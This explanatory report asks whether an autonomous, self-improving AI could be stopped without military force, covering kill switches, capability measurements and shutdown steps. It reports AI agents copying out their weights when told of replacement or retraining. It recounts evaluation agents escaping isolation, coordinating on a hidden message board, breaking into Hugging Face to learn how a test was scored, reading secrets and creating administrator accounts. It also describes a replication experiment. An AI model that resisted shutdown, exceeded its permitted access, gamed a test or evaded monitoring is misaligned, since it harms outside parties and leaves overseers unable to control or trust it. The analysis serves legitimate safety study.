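# Could an autonomous AI system be stopped without military force, and could society switch off the AI it depends on?

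## The claim that only military force could stop such a system

In a video clip that circulated on Instagram, Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, described an AI system that can improve itself by modifying its own code, set its own goals, act autonomously and gather its own resources. He said that in five to ten years such a system "would require military-grade intervention to be able to stop". The remark reached a wider public through Windows Central's article *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"*.

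Most AI services run on computers that their developer owns or rents, and the developer can shut the services down with a command. Suleyman's claim implies that this will no longer be true of one kind of system, and that a company's engineers, a cloud provider or a court would be unable to turn it off.

### What the claim covers, and from when

Windows Central credits the clip to an Instagram account but doesn't identify the interview or the recording date, so it is unclear when the five to ten years begin. The closest dated statement comes from an interview with Bloomberg (2025), published that December, in which Suleyman expected systems that set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously to start emerging in "the next five years — maybe 10 years". That would be between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. He had given a similar estimate two years earlier, in a podcast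 interview excerpted in Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023). He agreed with the interviewer that a model acting on its own against human efforts to control it was a concern for ten or more years away, and added that designing models for autonomy and self-improvement could bring the date forward.

The claim also applies only to a system with all four abilities, and Suleyman told Bloomberg that he saw no indication of existing systems improving themselves or operating autonomously. That assessment soon became outdated. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suleyman called the incident "remarkable", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*.

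Suleyman offers the warning mainly as a reason not to build such systems. In a transcript published by The Singju Post as *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), he called an autonomous, self-improving superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at every task) the "anti-goal". A year later he told the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should have* (2026). Aligning a system here means making it reliably pursue what people want. Microsoft is developing an alternative that Suleyman calls "humanist superintelligence", so he has a commercial interest in the contrast, though that isn't evidence against his claim. The quoted remark doesn't explain why measures short of military force would fail, so the argument has to rest on the system's abilities.

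### What each ability adds to the difficulty

Suleyman worries most about self-improvement. In What Now with Trevor Noah's *Will AI Save Humanity or End It?* he distinguished a model that corrects its own output, such as a badly drawn hand, from one that rewrites its own code to perform better on some objective. He considered the rewriting of code a significantly greater risk than anything else in AI development so far. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he explained that it means "taking a human out of the loop". People ordinarily train a new version of a model, test it and decide whether to release it, and they can stop at any of those steps. A system that retrains itself bypasses those checks. It would also be harder for responders to find and understand, because a search for the original file would miss the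 altered one, and tests on last month's version may reveal little about this month's.

An agent with an assigned task should finish when the task is done, and its operators can guess from the task where it will go next. Neither is true of a system that chooses its own goals. Any capable planner could also have reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody had built in a drive to survive, because a system that has been switched off achieves none of its goals. How strongly real systems behave this way has to be tested by experiment.

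An autonomous agent acts without asking permission, so people lose the chance to refuse an action before it happens. Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft's experimental shopping agent sometimes bought the wrong thing, but that it was "quite safe" because it would ask permission before each action. If an agent doesn't ask, stopping it depends on someone noticing what it has already done.

The claim that only military force could stop such a system rests largely on its ability to gather resources (money, accounts, computing capacity), which is the ability Suleyman mentions least. His lists in the Bloomberg interview and The National (2025) include only the other three, and in The National he concluded that those three together "look like we couldn't control it". But a developer could still stop a system it can't control by cutting the power, as long as the system runs only on the developer's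 machines. Once the system can rent or break into computers elsewhere and set up a working copy of itself there, which researchers call self-replication, no single owner can turn it off. The other three abilities make a system harder to predict and quicker to act, but they do not by themselves prevent its owner from shutting it down.

### What is physically there to stop

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing while stored on a disk. To produce an answer or an action, a computer has to load the weights into memory and run calculations on them, a process called inference. Training, the earlier process that produces the weights, is much more expensive. The largest models need many specialised chips for inference, usually in a data centre, with a steady supply of electricity and cooling. Network connections carry requests in and actions out.

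The remaining part is the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. A model with a harness is an agent, which can act over many steps. In a USA Today article published in September 2026, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. Just as an understudy can replace an actor, a harness that loses its connection to OpenAI's models can switch to Anthropic's, then to a model on a private cloud, then to a Chinese one.

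Each of these parts offers a way of interrupting the system, and the loss of each leaves something behind.

| Part | What its loss stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All computation at the site | Weights on the site's disks; copies elsewhere |
| Chips | Inference on that hardware | The weights, which other hardware can run |
| Network connection | Actions beyond the site | A model that may still be running inside it |
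| Harness | The agent's memory, tools and instructions | The model, ready for another harness |
| Weights | Any restart from that copy | Other copies; a harness that can call another model |

Nguyen argues that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, because a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere online, often across several computers. This goes too far as a general rule. A harness cannot do anything without a model, and every company that sells access to a model can refuse to serve it. Such refusals would not block open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without asking a company. But if a system is dangerous because it has retrained itself into something unusually capable, replacing its model with an ordinary one would preserve its instructions and memory but remove much of the danger.

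Hardware is easier to locate than code, but harder to locate than the machinery of earlier dangerous technologies. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, contrasts nuclear weapons with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas artificial general intelligence needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which the talk places in dozens of facilities around the world. A government could list that many facilities. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so a copy could end up on unlisted machines.

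### What counts as military, and what counts as stopping

Suleyman did not define "military-grade" in the quoted remark, but a workable approach is to classify measures by who can carry them out. Ordinary measures are those that a developer, cloud provider, network operator, police force or court can take under peacetime law without armed force. Military-grade measures are those that only a state's armed forces or intelligence services can carry out, such as air strikes, large cyber operations or an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that damages electronics). Cutting power to a data centre is therefore an ordinary measure if a utility does it on a judge's order, but a military one if it is done by destroying the nearby substation with a missile.

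"Stopping" a system can also mean either containing it or eradicating it. Containment means preventing the system from acting further or spreading, though it may still exist. Eradication means removing every copy that could be run again. Suppose an agent runs in one data centre and has installed copies on three rented servers. Cutting power to the data centre achieves neither, because the three copies keep running. If the rental companies also disconnect their servers, and there are no other copies, the system is contained. Eradicating it requires deleting the weights from all four places, along with any backup that a technician might later restore without knowing what it contains.

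Suleyman uses "containment" more broadly than incident responders do. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he used it to mean giving AI systems a limited scope and making them check in with their users. With Trevor Noah, he spoke of restricting the mass spread of very powerful systems. Both are precautions taken before anything goes wrong, whereas incident responders contain a system after something has gone wrong. In a 2025 essay, *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he wrote that no one yet has "reassuring answers" about how to contain or align these systems. Even if that is true of design, it doesn't settle whether responders could disconnect a particular system during an incident.

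### The kill switch as a metaphor

Public debate mostly blurs these distinctions by using "kill switch" for any mechanism prepared in advance to halt an AI system quickly. USA Today calls the term a catch-all phrase and gives examples that include cutting a server's power, building restraints into chips, and isolating an agent from the systems it can reach. Members of Congress have introduced bills under that name.

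Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, a nonpartisan American research organisation, told USA Today that stopping an AI in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", by pulling the plug or blocking its internet connection. On a global level, the equivalent might go as far as shutting down the internet, according to the same article. Vermeer's colleagues at RAND use "loss of control" for AI systems that operate in ways their developers or users did not intend and outside human control, and "rogue AI" for a system responsible for such an event. Neither definition specifies how many buildings the system occupies, which on Vermeer's account determines how hard it is to stop.

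The emergency stop metaphor is misleading when an agent runs at more than one site. The emergency stop in a factory works because it is attached to a single machine and pressing it does little more than interrupt a shift. An agent may be running in several places under several owners, and a button at one company doesn't stop another company's models. Even a switch that worked perfectly might not be used. Vermeer points out that shutting off a data centre halts everything else running there, which exposes the company to legal liability and angry customers. He argues that if the people in charge of the switch aren't liable for the damage that follows from not using it, it may never be rational for them to use it.

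Suleyman sees another obstacle to using the switch. In the remarks carried by Financial Express, he said that an AI that "thinks that it has rights" would be much harder to turn off, interrupt or control. He was criticising Anthropic for treating the moral status of its Claude models as an open question, and his prediction is conjecture. It still adds to Vermeer's point, because a switch is of little use if the people who control it come to doubt whether it is right to use it.

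President Trump has shown no such worry. In a September 2026 post quoted by USA Today, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A day earlier, when a reporter asked him about regulating the industry, he complained of "negative forces" raising things that would never happen, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to him. In his post, he wrote about who should decide, but he did not say how the decision would be carried out. A president who ordered a shutdown would still need someone with access to the machines.

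Suleyman's claim could therefore be wrong in two opposite ways. Ordinary means might be enough, because even a system with all four abilities needs chips, electricity and a network, and somebody owns each of them. Or military force might not be enough, because a strike can destroy a data centre but leave untouched a copy on a rented server in another country. Which is closer to the truth depends on what each means of stopping the system can reach and how much harm it would cause. That harm grows as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI that runs in the same data centres, or on the same models, as the system being turned off.

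## How far current AI systems have the four abilities

Researchers test the four abilities in Suleyman's claim one at a time, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. There is a widely used measure of autonomy, and several groups have run laboratory tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers. Most of the evidence on self-improvement comes from inside AI companies, which decide how much of it to publish, and goals are the hardest of the four to test.

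### Autonomy

The usual measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it fitted the curve 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), which predicts the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is one half.

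METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. An agent's success rate at its 50% horizon also varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

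By this measure, progress has been fast. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction already looked much too conservative by March.

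The highest figures are the least reliable. To measure an agent, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, and few of its tasks are hard enough. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured. If an agent completes most of the long tasks, METR can tell that it is above a certain level, but not how far above. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

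There are problems lower down the scale too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Fithian (2026) re-analysed the same data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart doesn't mean that each doubling was equally difficult.

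Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

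Data from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time on the companies' own research work. His estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure in the models' favour. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths 33 to 41 times greater. Some of this gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference would not explain all of it.

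But agents are also improving at real work. In its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An agent that fails at about two out of three of these longer tasks still needs someone to check its work, but it can do a great deal before anyone checks.

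### Self-improvement

Suleyman means a system that rewrites and retrains itself without people. AI companies measure how much their current models help build the next ones, which is a weaker ability. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

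Having AI do a large share of the work doesn't necessarily make progress faster, so Anthropic also watches for the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR was less sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

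METR's doubt came from an investigation its staff carried out inside Anthropic over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and access to data on unreleased models. METR published the results the same day in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

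The main public evidence for the doubling is an index that combines Anthropic's benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

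The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

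Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are of little help. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, most of the extra output isn't reaching the finished models, which are improving only about twice as fast. But people may misjudge how long their work would have taken without help.

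Whether a system can be stopped depends most on whether people remain part of AI development, and so far they do. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up its research mainly by assisting researchers and less by working autonomously. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI also warned that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A developer can therefore still stop improving its models by not starting the next training run.

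That could change within a few years. Faster research produces a better model sooner, and the better model can take over more of the research. If AI systems took over all of it, they would design and train their successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. METR found no clear sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the results as consistent with full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. He calls this a naive extrapolation and accepts that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear.

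### Gathering resources and making copies

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), from the research group Palisade, reports the most direct test of self-replication. The researchers gave an agent control of one computer and told it to break into a second one and set up a working copy of a model and its harness there. No one helped the agent during a run. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

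| Model | Successes in runs without a refusal | Successes in all runs | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% | Qwen's |
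| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% | Qwen's |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% | Its own |

The improvement from one generation to the next is too large to be chance, even though the samples are small (with 36 runs, a measured rate of 81% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 65% to 90%). GPT-5.4 declined the task in more than half of its runs, and its success rate falls to 15% if those runs count as failures. A refusal, however, reflects how a developer has trained a model rather than what the model can do.

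The copies could also make further copies. In a separate trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when they ended the trial. This was a single demonstration, and in repeated tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copying step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

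The experiment was much easier than the real world in several respects. The researchers built the target computers, each with one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have. They told the agents to replicate and which computer to attack. The target also had to have the specialised chips needed to run the model, which only a small share of computers reachable over the internet have. Air and colleagues consider finding such machines the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

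The last column of the table shows that the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights, not their own. Claude and GPT models run on servers that their users can't reach into, and the researchers had no access to their weights. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore shows that it can install a model on a computer it has broken into, but not that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems, which it would have to do to escape. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, and it runs on a single chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent, but it is a much weaker system than the one Suleyman describes.

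Other tests covered individual steps. Air and colleagues report that success rates in replication evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also describe RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests that covers obtaining resources, copying weights out, installing them elsewhere and staying in place. In 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. RepliBench scores each step separately, however, and an agent that can do every step may still fail to combine them. Palisade combined several steps in one run.

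Developers now give less weight to autonomous replication than they once did. Anthropic dropped it from the capability thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not affect whether the company releases a model. Both changes came before Palisade's results.

A system that can copy itself may still be unable to keep the copy running. If cut off from its developer, it would have to hold on to its computers or pay for new ones, repair its own faults and carry on for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. On that evidence, AI systems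 could not yet keep themselves running for long without people.

Palisade's results three months later weaken one part of that assessment, because they show that current models can break into an easy target and set up a working copy without help. The other part still largely holds, because the longest chain in the experiment lasted less than three hours and none of the agents had to earn money or recover after being found. If Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI is roughly right, half an hour also remains a fair estimate of the length of real work tasks that agents can do reliably. METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 doesn't contradict this, because it is for tidy tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

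### Setting goals

Suleyman's claim is about a system that chooses its own goals. An AI system can also cause harm while pursuing an assigned goal, if it uses means that nobody wanted. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on an evaluation that OpenAI had set them. Palisade's experiment doesn't test whether AI systems choose their own goals, because the researchers instructed the systems to replicate. Air and colleagues make this point themselves, distinguishing a system's capability to replicate from its propensity to try.

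They summarise three studies of propensity, all of which placed models in situations designed to provoke a reaction:

- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a group of connected computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models attempted to replicate.
- Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models that they were about to be replaced. Some of them sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server.
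- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a comparison group.

The study by Greenblatt and colleagues comes closest to what Suleyman describes, because nobody had asked the model to escape. But the model acted on a reluctance to do harm that Anthropic had trained into it, not on a new aim, and it was resisting what it had been led to expect the company would do. Without prompts of this kind, the behaviour seems to be rare or absent. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, even as success rates rose. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to replicate.

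This is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary assignment can also give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, and developers are training agents for longer and longer tasks. An agent carrying out an assignment would be more predictable than one that had chosen its own goal, but not necessarily easier to stop.

### Forecasts for 2030 to 2035

Bengio and colleagues did not predict how fast AI would progress even up to 2030, when Suleyman's window opens. They considered it plausible that progress would slow down, continue at its present rate or, if AI begins to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

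Forecasters who extrapolate from software expect AI to have the relevant abilities well before the window opens. The leaders of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* that agents would complete software tasks that take a person months by about now, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. They have since revised these forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

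Naam objects that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100, but he concedes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. The gap would close in a little over two years at one doubling every four months, the recent pace on METR's tasks. At the older pace of one every seven months, it would close in about four years, almost exactly when Suleyman's window begins. Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's results on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than these forecasts assumed. A few months of data from one company can't show whether the slower growth will last.

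A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave median dates more than a decade after the end of Suleyman's window. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

The two groups forecast different things. The AI Futures Project's figures are for software work, where AI is strongest and a computer can often check the result. The institute's panel estimated when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on whichever occupation AI masters last. AI could automate most software research by 2030 and still not meet the panel's definition for another twenty years.

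Suleyman's system falls between the two. It would need more than skill at software, because it would also have to obtain computers and keep them, but it would not need to outperform the best lawyers or managers. The forecasts based on software tasks suggest that his date for self-improvement may be too late. They are much weaker evidence about when a system could keep itself running against its owner's wishes, because those tasks have clear instructions and nobody tries to interrupt the agent.

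## Shutting down a system that runs on its developer's servers

A model that runs only on computers its developer owns or rents is the easiest kind to stop, because one company controls the machines, the network and the weights. The models behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's machines throughout the attack, which lasted several days. OpenAI began shutting the agents down within six hours of the alert that led it to them, but that alert came eight days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face's systems.

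### The steps of an ordinary shutdown

An ordinary shutdown has seven steps, although responders may take several at once or change the order.

1. Notice the behaviour. Monitoring software raises an alert, and an engineer on call decides whether it matters. The software may be watching the wrong activity, or the engineer may judge it harmless.
2. Identify the agents. Security staff match the activity to particular runs, accounts and machines. This is hard when many agents share one password, because the logs show the same user for all of them.
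3. Revoke credentials. Whoever runs each affected service cancels the passwords and keys that the agents hold. An agent that has created its own account, or can generate new keys, keeps its access.
4. Cut network access. The developer's network engineers or its cloud provider block connections out of the agents' machines. Any service that stays open to the agents may still pass their traffic on.
5. Stop inference. The engineers who run the computing cluster end the programs that run the model. They may miss some, or an automatic scheduler may start new ones.
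6. Power down. The data centre's operator switches the machines off. This stops everyone else's work on them too, and it erases the contents of their memory, which investigators may need.
7. Check what remains. Security staff look for accounts, keys, programs and copies of the weights, and rebuild any machine they can't trust. They will miss whatever is in a place they didn't think to search.

Steps three to six mostly consist of giving commands. The first two require people to interpret evidence, and nobody is likely to order the later steps until someone has done that.

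The victim of an attack can do less than the developer. It can cancel its own credentials and block traffic to its own systems without knowing who is attacking, but it can't stop the model. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each carried out part of the shutdown, about a week apart, and neither knew at first that the other was dealing with the same agents.

### The July 2026 incident

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day. METR studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It did not examine how OpenAI detected and stopped them, so that part relies on OpenAI's own account.

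The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on the server that supplied their software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

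Many of these agents had been given tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's package server |
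| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find the intrusion, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production systems |
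| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents on the board stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack |
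| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

### The warnings before the break-in

The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI a chance to prevent the attack two weeks before it happened. Responders noticed that something was scanning the internal network and traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also saw agents using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The first two steps of a shutdown had therefore worked, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

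Around 26 May, an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

By 5 July responders had stronger evidence. The agents had overloaded the package server, and responders investigating the failure found an unauthorised account and programs the agents had installed. They took the server offline and had a clean replacement running early the next day. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its importance, according to OpenAI, even though responders had found it eight days earlier. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight agents were on the internet again.

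### What stopped the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once. The eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, because so many stopped together and none had mentioned that their time was about to run out, but it doesn't know what the cause was. OpenAI says it discovered the problem a week later, so this probably wasn't a deliberate response, and Hugging Face may have been lucky.

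Hugging Face dealt with the remaining agents on 13 July. The company had first noticed the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Its staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to remove the agents from a customer's machine that the agents had been using as a base. The company's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July, roughly 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal data.

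The agents that METR quotes resisted little when they were locked out. One considered creating a new access token, found that it lacked the access to do so and decided to wait. Another thought the errors came from an overloaded server and also waited, and a third posted on the message board that a credential had stopped working. This is only weak evidence of how a system with its own goals would react, because these agents were trying to pass a test and the ones that had organised the attack were already gone.

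### OpenAI's own shutdown

ExploitGym runs continued at OpenAI after the agents were locked out of Hugging Face, and on 19 July agents began to take over parts of OpenAI's own research network. An alert at 12:03 drew attention to the agents, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs.

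On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created and disabled 311 folders they had used for messages. It blocked ExploitGym from starting again and temporarily cut off all outbound network access for its research workloads. It also wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the rest of the affected cluster. These measures were enough, so OpenAI did not need to cut the power to a data centre.

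Connecting the two incidents took longer than stopping the runs. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders discovered the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI then announced its role, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

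Even with full control of its machines, OpenAI needed several more days to shut down every version of the research model. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI ended training and inference for the main model and the models derived from it. Staff then found another checkpoint, a version saved during training, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI contained the system but did not eradicate it, because it moved the checkpoints to restricted storage instead of deleting them.

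### Detection can take longer than shutdown

Two other incidents from the same summer also went unnoticed for longer than a shutdown should take. In one, the agents accessed Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but OpenAI learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. A kill switch would have been useless during those weeks because nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use it.

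AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, responded much faster. In 10 of 122 test runs, it found 19 cases of agents acting outside the limits of the test. Most came from one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, and all took place between 25 and 28 July. After the behaviour was flagged on 28 July, staff reviewed it within minutes, stopped the evaluations and disabled access. By then, up to three days had passed since the behaviour began, and an agent had already submitted a public pull request (a proposed change to a software project).

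A faster off switch would have made little difference in any of these cases unless someone had also noticed the problem sooner. The alert on 27 June involved a different kind of failure, because staff had noticed the behaviour and could have stopped it.

### The new emergency procedures

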